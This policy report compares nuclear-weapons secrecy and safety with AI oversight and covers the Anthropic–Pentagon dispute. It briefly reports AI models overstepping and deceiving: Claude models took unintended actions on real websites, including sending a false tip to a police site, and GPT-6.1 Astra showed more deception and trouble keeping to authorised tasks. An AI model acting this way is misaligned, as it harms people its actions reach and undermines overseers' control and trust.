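The new Congress meets in January 2027. Its Democratic majorities can refuse new spending, more lending capacity for the Office of Strategic Capital and a tax credit for data centres. They can also block the return of the $350 billion reconciliation plan, which would need a majority in both chambers. Until then, the old Congress can pass the permitting bill, and it has to agree on how to fund the government after 11 December, when the current temporary funding expires.

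A law against rescues would be much harder to pass, because Trump could veto it and overriding a veto takes two-thirds of both chambers. Only 13 House Democrats signed on to the October resolution, so it is unclear how many would still oppose a rescue if a large company were about to fail and the Pentagon called it essential.

The president's officials can act without a vote as long as they stay within existing laws and budgets. They can sign larger contracts, convert unpaid grants into shares and offer federal land. The Energy Department named 16 possible sites for data centres in April 2025. It can also lend hundreds of billions of dollars for energy projects under earlier laws. These loans would pay for power plants, not chips, but a builder that did not have to finance its own electricity supply could spend more on computers.

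The Treasury controls the Exchange Stabilization Fund, which exists to steady the dollar. In October 2025 it used the fund to promise Argentina $20 billion without asking Congress. Lending the same amount to American AI companies would cover 8 percent of the reference shortfall, but it would stretch the fund's legal purpose and probably be challenged in court. The Federal Reserve has more money and is independent of the president. Since 2010 it has been able to use its emergency powers only for broad programmes that the Treasury secretary approves, and it may not lend to insolvent borrowers. It could support the whole corporate bond market, as it did in 2020, which would help Microsoft and Alphabet borrow, but it could not legally rescue an individual bankrupt neocloud.

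The help officials can give on their own is also often the hardest for outsiders to see. Intel had to disclose the terms of its deal to its shareholders, and the Pentagon announces large contracts. But an exemption from debt rules or a cheap lease on federal land produces no comparable figure in the budget. Casar and Waters want AI companies to publish more about their debts and their financial ties to one another, and from January their party's committee chairs can summon officials and executives to explain them.

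## Secrecy and safety in the American nuclear weapons programme

Congress can question officials about a loan or a share purchase, but it has much more trouble overseeing classified work. The forecast under examination is that public money would make AI more secret and less safe. The American nuclear weapons programme is the best-documented test of that idea, since historians and auditors have studied decades of its records. Secrecy during the Second World War held back later invention, and the weapons plants, which regulated their own safety, contaminated the land around them. The US Navy's reactor programme was also secret and state-run, but it has kept a strong safety record. Safety depended less on secrecy than on whether someone independent of the people doing the work could stop it.

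### Secrecy orders on wartime patents

Normally an inventor who wants a patent has to publish the invention and gets a temporary monopoly in return. In July 1940, 17 months before the United States entered the war, Congress let the Patent Office withhold patents and order secrecy for inventions whose disclosure might harm national defence. An inventor who received a secrecy order could not describe the invention to anyone without permission. Violators faced up to two years in prison and a $10,000 fine, and there was no appeal.

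Four wartime agencies reviewed the applications. A secrecy order took effect as soon as one agency recommended it, but lifting it early required all four to agree, which took two to six months. Gross (2022), in *The Hidden Costs of Securing Innovation*, puts the total at about 11,200 orders, roughly one for every 25 patent applications. They covered radar, cryptography and synthetic rubber, among other subjects. Most stayed in force until 30 November 1945, when the Patent Office cancelled nearly all that remained. By the end of the year fewer than 800 were left, most of them on nuclear energy.

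Gross, an economist at Duke University, studied whether secrecy reduced later invention, which he measured by how often later patents cited the secret ones. Comparing secret patents directly with public ones would mislead, because officials had chosen the important inventions to keep secret. The secret patents received 2.6 more citations than others of the same type and year, against an average of 4.6. So Gross looked at how long each invention stayed secret. A secrecy order on an application from July 1940 could last more than five years, while one on an application from June 1945 lasted about five months. If secrecy reduced later invention, the early secret patents should have received fewer citations than the late ones, relative to public patents of the same type and year.

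Secrecy reduced follow-up work, at least by companies and inventors without a government research contract. Later patents were nearly 15 percent more likely to cite a secret invention from 1945 than one from 1940. The gap appeared in patents filed three or four years afterwards and then faded, so Gross concludes that secrecy prevented a generation of follow-up work but did not suppress the ideas permanently. Applications that officials reviewed but did not make secret showed no such pattern, which makes it more likely that secrecy itself was the cause.

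Secrecy also changed what companies worked on. Companies that received secrecy orders on a larger share of their patent applications were more likely to stop patenting in the same field, and this effect lasted until at least 1960. Small companies and those without government contracts account for most of it. Gross also searched five product catalogues from Du Pont, the largest American chemical manufacturer, for 572 chemical terms that first appeared in wartime patent titles. Almost none of the terms from secret patents appeared in the 1944 and 1946 catalogues, compared with about a tenth of the others, but the difference had disappeared by 1949.

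Patents are an imperfect measure of invention, since a company can keep its inventions as trade secrets. Gross thinks this is probably not the main explanation, because large companies, which can rely on trade secrets more easily, changed their behaviour less. He also left out the patents of the Manhattan Project, the wartime effort to build the atomic bomb, which stayed secret much longer. His estimates may therefore understate the harm done by nuclear secrecy.

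The secrecy orders kept technology out of public view. New technical words from secret patents became common in books and other patents only after 1945. Companies with government research contracts suffered no measurable loss, perhaps because they could get permission to share secret inventions with military suppliers. If the same held for AI, classified funding would do little harm to the developers that received it and more to small companies and researchers without it. But wartime secrecy was exceptional. Under the peacetime law Congress passed in 1951, officials issued 1,171 orders on 5.8 million patent applications between 2005 and 2015, or about one in 5,000.

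### How the weapons plants regulated themselves

The army engineers who ran the Manhattan Project from 1942 set their own safety rules, and nobody outside the project supervised them. Congress kept that arrangement in 1946, when it gave the work to a new civilian agency, the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC). The AEC owned the plants, hired private contractors to operate them, and was responsible for both producing the weapons and doing so safely.

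In 1954 Congress allowed private companies to own reactors and required them to get licences from the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), but it created no licence for the weapons plants. *Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board*, a Library of Congress history (Offenhauer 2009), describes how safety regulation of the two then diverged. At first both had loose standards. But the AEC had to defend its licensing decisions in public, so it wrote clearer rules for civilian reactors, hired more regulators and held hearings at which opponents could object. At the weapons plants it put safety orders into the contracts, and contractors treated them as "goals" to meet over time. The AEC depended on those contractors to reach its production targets, so it had little power to punish them.

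In 1974 Congress decided that one agency should not both promote and regulate nuclear power. A new independent body, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), took over licensing civilian reactors. The weapons plants went to another agency, which became part of the new Department of Energy in 1977 and was still responsible for both running the plants and regulating their safety.

The weapons reactors lacked the steel-and-concrete containment buildings that the law required at civilian power stations. Between 1979 and 1986, four reactors at Savannah River in South Carolina ran at power levels well above what their emergency cooling could have handled in an accident. Over three decades, more than 230 tons of radioactive material leaked from a uranium plant at Fernald, Ohio, into the surrounding river valley.

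GAO's *Better Oversight Needed For Safety And Health Activities At DOE's Nuclear Facilities* (1982) found that safety staff at some sites reported to the managers responsible for production. At headquarters, safety officials could not issue an order without the production offices' agreement, and disputes delayed some orders by up to four years.

The department replied that its safety record was excellent. GAO accepted that the department's figures for injuries and radiation exposure were as good as or better than those of most industries. But it cited the 1979 partial meltdown at Three Mile Island, a Pennsylvania power station, as proof that a good record does not show that procedures are sound. Injury rates also leave out waste that seeps into rivers and fires that workers put out just in time.

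Outside regulation did not guarantee safety, however, since the Three Mile Island plant was licensed when it had its accident. Nor did regulation always guarantee openness. After the Chernobyl disaster in 1986, the NRC asked a congressional committee to keep secret the details of 151 accidents at nuclear plants in other countries.

### Rocky Flats

The Rocky Flats plant, 16 miles northwest of Denver, began making plutonium cores for nuclear weapons in 1952. Fine pieces of plutonium can catch fire on their own in air, so workers handled the metal inside glove boxes, sealed cabinets with gloves built into the walls. The plant still had hundreds of fires, most of them small.

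In September 1957 a large fire in a plutonium building at Rocky Flats spread contamination beyond the site. People living nearby were not told until 1970, according to *Rocky Flats History* (2014), a timeline by the local campaign Rocky Flats Nuclear Guardianship.

The worst fire came in May 1969, when oily rags containing flecks of plutonium ignited in a building that held about 3.5 tonnes (7,641 pounds) of the metal. The roof almost burned through. *Rocky Flats Nuclear Facility*, an encyclopedia article, credits brave firefighting and luck with saving it. General Edward Giller of the AEC told Congress the next year that the fire had come close to contaminating hundreds of square miles. Cleaning up the building took two years. Independent scientists then found plutonium outside the plant, and residents learned about the 1957 fire only after that.

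Everyone in charge therefore knew about the danger of fire. Yet GAO's *Nuclear Health and Safety* (1988) reported that three departmental reviews since 1986 had produced 230 safety recommendations for the plant, and that fire and radiation protection were still among its main weaknesses. The auditors blamed inadequate attention from management.

On 6 June 1989 agents from the FBI and the Environmental Protection Agency raided the federally owned Rocky Flats weapons plant to look for evidence of environmental crimes. They could do so because federal waste laws applied to the weapons plants, even though nuclear licensing did not. Rockwell International, which operated the plant, pleaded guilty in 1992 and paid a fine of $18.5 million.

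The department suspended plutonium work in November 1989. It hoped to restart, and GAO's *Nuclear Weapons Complex* (1992) lists safety problems it had to resolve first, but the Cold War was over and production never resumed. In 1994 the department made plans to close the site. Its estimates in the mid-1990s put the clean-up at more than $35 billion and over 60 years. The contractor declared the work finished in October 2005, at a cost of about $7 billion. The department was still relying heavily on its contractor, and GAO found in 2006 that the department had not independently assessed the quality of key data.

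### The 1988 safety board

Chernobyl made Congress look harder at the weapons plants. Senator John Glenn of Ohio, where the Fernald plant was located, led the push for an outside body to oversee them. Some members of the House wanted it to have the power to shut down a dangerous plant. The Senate Armed Services Committee, which was responsible for nuclear weapons, wanted to ensure that safety officials could never halt production. The NRC did not want the job, partly because it had no experience of weapons work.

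Congress agreed in September 1988 to create a Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board of five experts. The board's *Board Enabling Legislation* allows it to investigate, demand documents and witnesses, and place inspectors at the plants. It sends its recommendations to the energy secretary, who normally has 45 days to reply. The secretary can reject them but has to explain the decision to Congress. If the board sees an imminent or severe threat, the president decides instead. The board cannot delay construction and does not oversee the safety of the weapons themselves.

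The law also gave the board access to classified information. In 1981 GAO thought an outside regulator would be the surest way to make oversight independent, but it did not recommend one, partly because of secrecy and the difficulty of getting into weapons plants. The board showed that Congress could overcome these obstacles by giving inspectors security clearances.

The energy secretaries accepted every formal recommendation in the board's first twenty years, perhaps because the board was persuasive, or because it recommended only what it expected the department to accept. Offenhauer wrote the history under an agreement with the board, so its favourable tone calls for some caution. The board also started work just as demand for plutonium disappeared, so it has had little chance to show whether it could insist on safety while the armed forces were pressing for more weapons. Offenhauer argues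 that the arms race had justified both the secrecy and putting production first, and that Congress acted partly because the race was fading.

The department otherwise continued to regulate itself. In 1993 its leaders promised to bring in outside regulation of worker safety over ten years, but by 1998, according to GAO's *Department of Energy* (1998), their position had become unclear. GAO's *Nuclear Safety* (2008) found the department still responsible for regulating more than 200 nuclear facilities where an accident could have serious consequences.

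### The Navy's reactors

In 1948 the Navy put Hyman Rickover, then a captain, in charge of developing a nuclear-powered submarine. Rickover also worked for the AEC, and the first nuclear submarine, *Nautilus*, went to sea in 1955. The programme still belongs to both the Navy and the Energy Department, so it has shared an owner with the weapons plants. Like them, it has relied on private contractors, and its reactor designs are secret.

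By the end of 2024 the Navy's ships had travelled more than 177 million miles on nuclear power, according to the Naval Nuclear Propulsion Program (2025). The programme had 97 reactors and more than 7,600 reactor-years of experience, and says it has harmed neither human health nor the environment. Two nuclear-powered submarines sank in the 1960s, but the Navy attributed neither loss to a reactor accident.

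A simple calculation shows how much such a record can prove. If the risk is the same every year and no serious accident has happened in 7,600 reactor-years, then with 95 percent confidence the yearly chance of one per reactor is below about

3 ÷ 7,600 ≈ 0.0004, or one in 2,500.

With 97 reactors in service, a risk at that upper limit would mean an accident about every 26 years, so even this very good record cannot show that the risk is negligible.

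The programme gives much of the credit to central control. One headquarters is responsible for every naval reactor from design to disposal, and its director serves for eight years, much longer than most officers stay in a post. Rickover believed that responsibility "can only reside and inhere in a single individual", who could always be identified after a failure.

Training is long and technical, because Rickover wanted operators to know why a procedure worked as well as what to do. Sailors spend 24 weeks studying reactor theory and another 24 weeks learning to run a reactor under supervision. They have to qualify again when they join a ship. Headquarters examines officers before they can serve as engineers and runs a course that every captain of a nuclear-powered ship must complete.

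Headquarters engineers also write the technical standards and station their own representatives at the laboratories, shipyards and main contractors to see that people follow them. The designs are conservative, and the reactors remain stable for a time even if the crew does nothing.

These engineers can also stop work. *NNBE Progress Report* (2003), a comparison of safety practice at NASA and in the Navy, found that a critical decision in the Navy's programme needed the agreement of all the technical managers concerned as well as the programme manager. Engineers could also reach the director quickly. At the Energy Department, by contrast, safety staff had needed the production offices' consent to issue an order.

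No outside regulator was responsible for the safety of naval reactors, which the 1988 law excludes from the safety board's remit. The case therefore counts against the view that only an outside body can keep a secret programme safe. Most of the evidence comes from the programme itself, but congressional auditors, who had criticised the weapons plants for years, reviewed the naval laboratories in 1991 and reported no significant deficiencies.

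The Navy also had advantages that the weapons plants lacked. It settled on one basic type of reactor, whereas the weapons complex had some 16 major sites with very different hazards. Sailors live close to the reactor, and the Navy could lose the ship in a serious accident, so safety mostly served military success. Foreign governments could also refuse to let the ships into their ports. When a weapons plant buried waste, the harm fell on its neighbours, often years later, and did not delay weapons deliveries.

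The Energy Department tried to copy the Navy. Admiral James Watkins, a former leader of the nuclear submarine force, became energy secretary in 1989 and said the department's old approach had been to "trust the contractors". He sent inspection teams to the plants and set up a nuclear safety office that reported directly to the secretary. Two of the safety board's first five members had worked under Rickover. Krahn, a former Navy reactor engineer on the board's staff, proposed the Navy's programme in *Naval Reactors (NR)* as a model for how the department should manage its technical staff.

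### Secrecy and missing checks

A secret programme can still have an independent check, meaning a person or office that understands the work, does not depend on the people doing it, and can stop it. The Navy's programme kept its designs secret but had such a check in its headquarters engineers, who answered to neither the shipyards nor the ships' captains. The safety staff at the weapons plants, by contrast, could not overrule the production managers.

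Secrecy helped the weapons plants go unchecked for so long. A 1966 internal report calling for major safety reforms did not become public for 21 years. Neighbours who did not know about the 1957 fire could not demand protection against the next one. Critics of civilian reactors, by contrast, could regularly raise their concerns at licensing hearings.

The Navy kept its reactor designs secret but disclosed much of its safety performance. The programme has published yearly environmental reports since the 1960s, and Naval Reactors' *Occupational Safety, Health, and Occupational Medicine Report* (2026) came out in August. A government could likewise classify what a military AI model does and still publish how often the model failed its tests.

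For long periods, outsiders could not easily tell whether a secret programme was run as safely as the Navy's or as poorly as Rocky Flats. The Navy's system also depended heavily on its leaders, since nobody outside had the power to overrule a careless director. An outside inspector with a security clearance reduces both problems, which is the best argument for having one even in a programme that seems well run.

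### Where the comparison with AI fails

The government owned nuclear technology from the start. It had a legal monopoly on reactors and the technical information about them until 1954, so the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) was policing itself when it oversaw the weapons plants. Private companies own the leading American AI models, so a government that buys from them could in principle check them independently. But the AEC could not punish contractors it relied on, and a defence ministry that relied on one or two AI developers would have the same difficulty. Military exemptions in AI laws could make oversight harder still, much as the 1954 law exempted the weapons plants from licensing.

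AI is also far easier to copy. A country that stole the drawings of a plutonium plant still had to build one, which took years and a great deal of money. Someone who steals a trained model gets a file that will run on any suitable computers. So keeping a model's weights secret can itself be a safety measure, which hiding a fire never was.

Civilian nuclear reactors came after military ones, and the companies that built the first of them drew on what their engineers had learned from naval and weapons work. Companies sold AI commercially from early on, and armed forces now buy models that the public already uses and outside researchers have tested. Users and researchers therefore find many faults without the government's help. This protection is weaker if the military version has different training or fewer restrictions, because the public tests would then have been done on a different system.

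Radioactive contamination can expose a secret programme. Scientists with no access to Rocky Flats could find plutonium in the soil outside the fence, but a classified AI system that gives commanders bad advice leaves nothing comparable to measure. The Navy's engineers also knew what pressures and temperatures a reactor could withstand, so they could write standards and check a shipyard's work against them. AI developers have no equally reliable way to tell whether a model will behave safely in an untested situation, so even an office with Rickover's authority would struggle to know when to intervene.

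## What AI developers must disclose and which safety limits hold when the state is the customer

Secrecy kept out the people who might have demanded safer weapons plants. AI developers in late 2026 are more open than those plants were, because European and state laws make them publish some of their safety work and outside evaluators now work inside Anthropic and OpenAI. Most of these protections no longer apply when the customer is an army or an intelligence agency. The public loses less when a ministry buys a finished commercial model, which outsiders have already tested, than when officials develop one in a classified laboratory, where people outside government might never examine it.

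### What private developers publish

Leading developers publish a safety policy that describes the dangerous capabilities they test for, such as helping to make biological weapons, and the precautions they will take if a model develops them. They also publish a report, often called a system card, on each new model. Both practices began voluntarily, and laws in Europe and California now require something similar.

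Under the EU AI Act, a company that sells a general-purpose model in Europe must document it for regulators and publish a summary of the training data. If training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, the law presumes the model poses a "systemic risk". The developer must then also test it for dangerous behaviour, reduce the risks, protect the model against theft and report serious incidents. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine developers up to 3 percent of their worldwide turnover. Most of the documents go to the Commission, so the public sees only a small part of them.

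California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act took effect in January 2026 and covers models that took more than 10²⁶ operations to train. Developers with yearly revenue above $500 million must publish a safety policy and follow it, report on each new model when they release it, and tell the state's emergency office about a critical safety incident within 15 days. They must also send that office confidential summaries of the risks from models they use only internally. The fine for a violation is at most $1 million, which is small for companies of this size. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, requires developers to report incidents within 72 hours.

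The California law requires companies to describe their precautions but sets no safety standard for their models. Much therefore depends on what companies choose to disclose. In *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), Anthropic reported that its Claude models had taken unintended actions on real websites, including some run by US government agencies. One model sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police website for unsolved murders. The police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable", according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026).

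### What outside evaluators can see

Outside evaluators gained much closer access in the autumn of 2026. METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI models can do, has six staff with employee-like access at Anthropic. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) compares them to the examiners whom regulators station inside large banks. Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. A month later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026) announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, though OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask for delays.

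METR's November report on Anthropic, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, shows what this access can add. METR estimated that the company's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. In a separate review, it found that Anthropic's August risk report had understated the acceleration. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR considered most informative, saying it could help other developers speed up.

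Both companies gave the evaluators access by choice. METR can tell the public that something looks wrong, but it cannot stop a release, so it lacks part of what made the Navy's reactor engineers effective.

### The military exemptions

The EU AI Act does not apply to AI systems sold or used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes", whether by armies or private contractors. Because the purpose must be exclusive, a developer that sells the same model to the public and to a defence ministry keeps its ordinary duties for the model, and a military system that a police force later adopts for ordinary policing becomes subject to the Act.

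The Council of Europe's convention on AI, which opened for signature in September 2024, commits governments to protect human rights and democracy when they use AI, but it excludes "matters relating to national defence". Governments also need not apply it to activities that protect their national security, although those activities must still comply with international law.

California's law defines catastrophic risk to exclude lawful activity of the federal government, and it lets developers redact what they publish to protect national security. It also does not apply where it "strictly conflicts" with the terms of a federal contract, so a secrecy clause in a Pentagon contract could override the duty to publish a report on a military version of a model. The developer would still have to report on the public version.

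These exemptions remove duties to regulators and the public, but other laws still apply. The US Constitution still limits searches, and the law of war still protects civilians. However, outsiders have less chance of finding out whether officials are respecting those limits.

### What President Trump ordered in June 2026

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which Trump signed on 5 June, replaced President Biden's October 2024 memorandum. Biden's officials had published a list of forbidden uses of AI alongside the earlier memorandum, including removing people from decisions to launch nuclear weapons. The public text of NSPM-11 has no such list.

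Trump organised the policy around adoption, adaptation, assurance and accountability. Agencies must make the most advanced models available to their staff "without delay", and may adapt commercial products or develop AI themselves. These systems must all be "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable", and agencies must test them. Agencies may not use AI to censor free speech or to conduct "unauthorized or unlawful surveillance activities", but they may still use it for surveillance that existing law permits.

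The assurance rules also require agencies to ensure that no company can "prevent use of, disable or degrade" a system that the armed forces depend on. Agencies must cancel contracts, as far as the law allows, with companies, including subcontractors, that have repeatedly acted against the policy. An agency can grant an exception for up to a year but must report it to two White House advisers. Lawyers at Crowell & Moring (2026) expect the four headings to become requirements in government contracts.

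The memorandum binds federal agencies because the president can give them orders. A later president can revoke it. Nobody can sue the government for breaking it, since Trump stated that it creates no right "enforceable at law or in equity by any party", but people can still sue over a breach of the constitution or a statute if they learn of it. EPIC, a privacy advocacy group, calls the promises about civil liberties "lip service" in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026).

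That judgement is too harsh on testing and probably fair on disclosure. Trump gave the National Security Agency (NSA) and other agencies 120 days to propose standard methods for testing national-security AI, and ordered research on reliability. But he did not require agencies to publish test results. He put the most sensitive instructions in a classified annex and let officials decide whether to publish the testing methods.

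### Autonomous weapons and internal oversight

The Department of Defense issued *DoD Directive 3000.09 Autonomy in Weapon Systems* in 2012 and revised it in January 2023. The directive requires senior officials to review most weapons that can select and attack targets without human intervention, once before development and again before use. Commanders must be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force.

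The directive does not ban killer robots, though people often think it does. Michael Horowitz, the Pentagon official who presented the 2023 version, told reporters that it "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system" (Breaking Defense, 2023). Human Rights Watch (2023) pointed out that officials can waive the reviews and that the directive does not apply to the CIA, which has played an active role in armed drone strikes.

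Trump gave the Pentagon 90 days, until 3 September 2026, to update the directive. A week after the order, Senator Ruben Gallego wrote to the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, to ask how the department would limit the danger to soldiers and allies if a quick revision shortened testing or weakened human judgement (Gallego, 2026). Tan (2026) reported in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* that the update was still pending in late July and that "autonomous weapons" had no agreed meaning.

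Congress could turn the directive into law. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) describes a draft that the Senate Armed Services Committee finished on 10 June. Operators would have to be able to supervise and stop a weapon, and the Pentagon would have to keep records of how the weapon chose its targets. The draft would forbid using AI to decide whether to launch a nuclear weapon, but not using it to choose nuclear targets. It would also set up a register of failures and near misses.

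The same draft urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of these technologies. The Pentagon's independent testing office would check that the weapons work, but the administration proposed cutting that office's funding by two-thirds in its budget request for the year. The draft has no legal force until both chambers pass it and the president signs it.

Inspectors general, the internal auditors of federal departments, can investigate classified programmes. The Pentagon's inspector general has less independence than most, because the defence secretary can block an investigation into sensitive operations or intelligence if he considers it necessary for national security. Congress must be told within 30 days. Trump dismissed the Pentagon's inspector general, along with more than a dozen others, in January 2025.

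The committees that oversee the armed forces and intelligence agencies can also see classified material, question officials and withhold money. These powers helped bring about the 1988 nuclear safety board. But the committees rely heavily on the agencies to tell them what to look for.

| Rule | Effect on military and intelligence use | Who controls it |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | None where the use is exclusively military or for national security | European Commission and national regulators |
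| Council of Europe convention | Defence excluded, national security optional | Governments that join |
| California's frontier law | Gives way to a conflicting federal contract | State attorney general |
| NSPM-11 | Binding on federal agencies | The president |
| Directive 3000.09 | Binding on the Pentagon but not the CIA | The defence secretary, who also answers to the president |
| Limits in a supplier's contract | Binding on the buyer while the contract lasts | The supplier and the buyer |

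### The terms Anthropic and the Pentagon wanted

A supplier can also write safety limits into its contract. Anthropic did this, and the dispute that followed is the best evidence so far of what happens when a developer and a military customer disagree. The fullest account is the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), in which Judge Rita Lin quotes emails, memos and social-media posts from both sides.

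American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. From March 2025 the Pentagon used Claude Gov, a version for national-security work. The commercial version has software that can detect harmful activity and sometimes block it. In Claude Gov, that software only records a risk score for each prompt, and Anthropic cannot see the scores. Anthropic's usage policy allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. Anthropic could not see the Pentagon's prompts and had no technical means of enforcing these limits.

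In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to remove every restriction and accept "all lawful uses". On 9 January 2026 Hegseth ordered similar wording in every Pentagon contract for AI services. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those on surveillance and autonomous weapons.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said Claude was not yet reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, where a mistake could be grave. On surveillance, the company objected that AI "fundamentally changes what is possible" in ways that existing law was not written to address. Amodei repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

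Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated for the Pentagon, objected to terms that would constrain the department "beyond what is in the law". He also said that Anthropic's leaders had wanted the Pentagon to phone them in real time for permission to make an exception. If his account is right, the worry about a supplier's veto was reasonable, because a commander could hardly accept that during a battle. Michael also complained that an Anthropic executive had questioned the use of Claude in an operation, though Amodei had told the Pentagon that the company did not object to that use.

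The dispute was about whether existing law is a sufficient limit. If AI makes legal kinds of surveillance far more powerful, "all lawful uses" permits things that Congress never considered. The Pentagon answered that elected leaders, not company executives, should close such a gap. That is a strong argument about who should decide, but Amodei objected to autonomous weapons mainly on grounds of reliability, and leaving the decision to elected leaders does not make an unreliable weapon safe.

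### What the government did

Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept his terms or be declared a supply-chain risk. He also threatened to use the Defense Production Act, a law that lets the government direct private production, to compel Anthropic to provide Claude without the restrictions, which implied that the company he was threatening to label a security risk was also essential to national security.

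Amodei publicly refused on 26 February. The next afternoon Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and gave departments such as the Pentagon six months to phase it out. Hegseth then announced that no military contractor could do business with the company. On 4 March Anthropic received the formal designation, which shuts a supplier out of sensitive defence systems. Congress created this power in 2010 to protect against sabotage by adversaries.

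The same day, Michael emailed Amodei a new draft and wrote that "we are very close here". From April, officials discussed using Anthropic's new model, Mythos, for cyber defence, and news reports said the NSA had begun deploying it. Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026) described the government as defending the label while working out how to adopt Mythos.

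Anthropic told the court that the sanctions would cut its 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars". Even $2 billion would be ten times the $200 million ceiling of its Pentagon contract. The loss would extend beyond the contract because many of Anthropic's other customers also sell to the military. A government can therefore have great influence over a developer while providing only a small part of its income.

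### What the courts ruled

Anthropic sued in two courts because the government had used two statutes. According to its brief to the federal appeals court in Washington (Anthropic, 2026), the designation in the California case rested on a defence procurement law, and the one in the Washington case on a supply-chain law from 2018.

In California, Judge Lin suspended the government's measures in March and ruled for Anthropic on most claims on 27 August. She found that officials had violated the company's right to free speech by punishing it for its public criticism, and had not given it a hearing first. The government had warned that Anthropic might switch Claude off during an operation. When the evidence showed that the company could not access a model once the Pentagon had installed it, the government argued instead that Anthropic might supply a sabotaged update. But cloud providers and the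 Pentagon test every new model themselves before using it.

The Washington court gave the government much more leeway. On 8 April it refused to suspend the designation, weighing harm to "a single private company" against having judges manage military AI "during an active military conflict". On 25 September it upheld the designation by two votes to one. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* quotes Judge Gregory Katsas as finding that Hegseth "did not transgress any limits on his authority". *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the majority found "ample support" for the label.

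Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case on 13 October, arguing that the ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. The case was still open in November. In California, the government was expected to appeal, according to Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026). The Pentagon treats the company as a banned supplier, which Michael confirmed in September, as the Washington Examiner's *Pentagon confirms Anthropic remains a ‘supply chain risk’ despite court ruling* reported.

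Neither court ruled that a supplier may control how the armed forces use its product. The California ruling protects Anthropic's right to refuse and to criticise, but Lin wrote that the Pentagon was "undisputedly free to select the AI vendor of its choice".

### What rival developers accepted

The government had other suppliers available. OpenAI made its own deal with the Pentagon hours after the action against Anthropic, according to Huamani (2026), in *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'*. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) describes a contract that allows all lawful purposes but sets some limits, including no mass domestic surveillance and no directing of autonomous weapons. OpenAI relied on existing law, on running the model only in the cloud with its own safety software, and on having cleared employees involved. Amodei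 told his staff that these safeguards were "safety theater". He was a competitor who had just lost the business, but OpenAI's reliance on existing law does leave Anthropic's objection about surveillance unanswered.

Some OpenAI and Google employees, acting in a personal capacity, filed a brief supporting Anthropic, and associations representing much of the technology industry backed the company in court. Their support did not change the contracts. If one developer refuses a use and another accepts it, the refusal protects the public only as long as the first developer's model is clearly better.

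### Early access to new models

Trump also signed an executive order on 2 June 2026, three days before NSPM-11, that set up a voluntary framework for assessing the cyber capabilities of frontier models (Fudan University, *From Industry Deregulation to Security Integration*, 2026). Companies would give officials access to their models up to 30 days before release. The order explicitly creates no licensing requirement.

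On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. OpenAI initially limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) concludes that this amounts to licensing in practice.

These episodes suggest that governments do not always loosen safety limits, since officials held back commercial products that the developers were ready to sell. But the public cannot tell what the officials tested or what standard they applied. In early November the administration was refusing to release information about its AI testing framework, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026). Companies that sell models to the government also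 depend on it for permission to sell to everyone else, which makes it riskier for them to refuse a military contract.

### Safety work when private money is short

Public money could leave the public no worse off if private developers cut safety work whenever money runs short. They plausibly do, because a company that is losing money needs new products quickly, and chips used for safety tests cannot serve customers at the same time. Investors worried about losses may also have little patience for research that takes years to pay off.

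OpenAI's recent conduct suggests the opposite. Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) reported on 28 September that the company had dropped the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model fell short of company standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model does what its developer intends. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model showed more deception and had more trouble keeping to authorised tasks. OpenAI was trying to raise tens of billions of dollars at the time, so the delay was presumably expensive.

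But the decision came a week before share prices peaked, so it shows how OpenAI acted under competitive pressure, not after a crash. The later evidence is weaker. OpenAI announced its four outside assessors in November, as prices were falling, and wrote in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that stricter requirements were slowing its releases. It also released a successor model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November, and outsiders have little basis for judging whether it met the standard by a wide margin.

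On 3 December, Anthropic's interpretability team, which studies how models work internally, narrowed its plans. It now favours safety work that can produce useful results within 18 months over a full explanation of models. Jack Lindsey's *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026) gives scientific reasons for the change, namely that a complete account had proved difficult and simpler tools were already useful for monitoring. A shortage of money in a harsher market is an unlikely explanation, because Anthropic's record share sale was only two weeks old.

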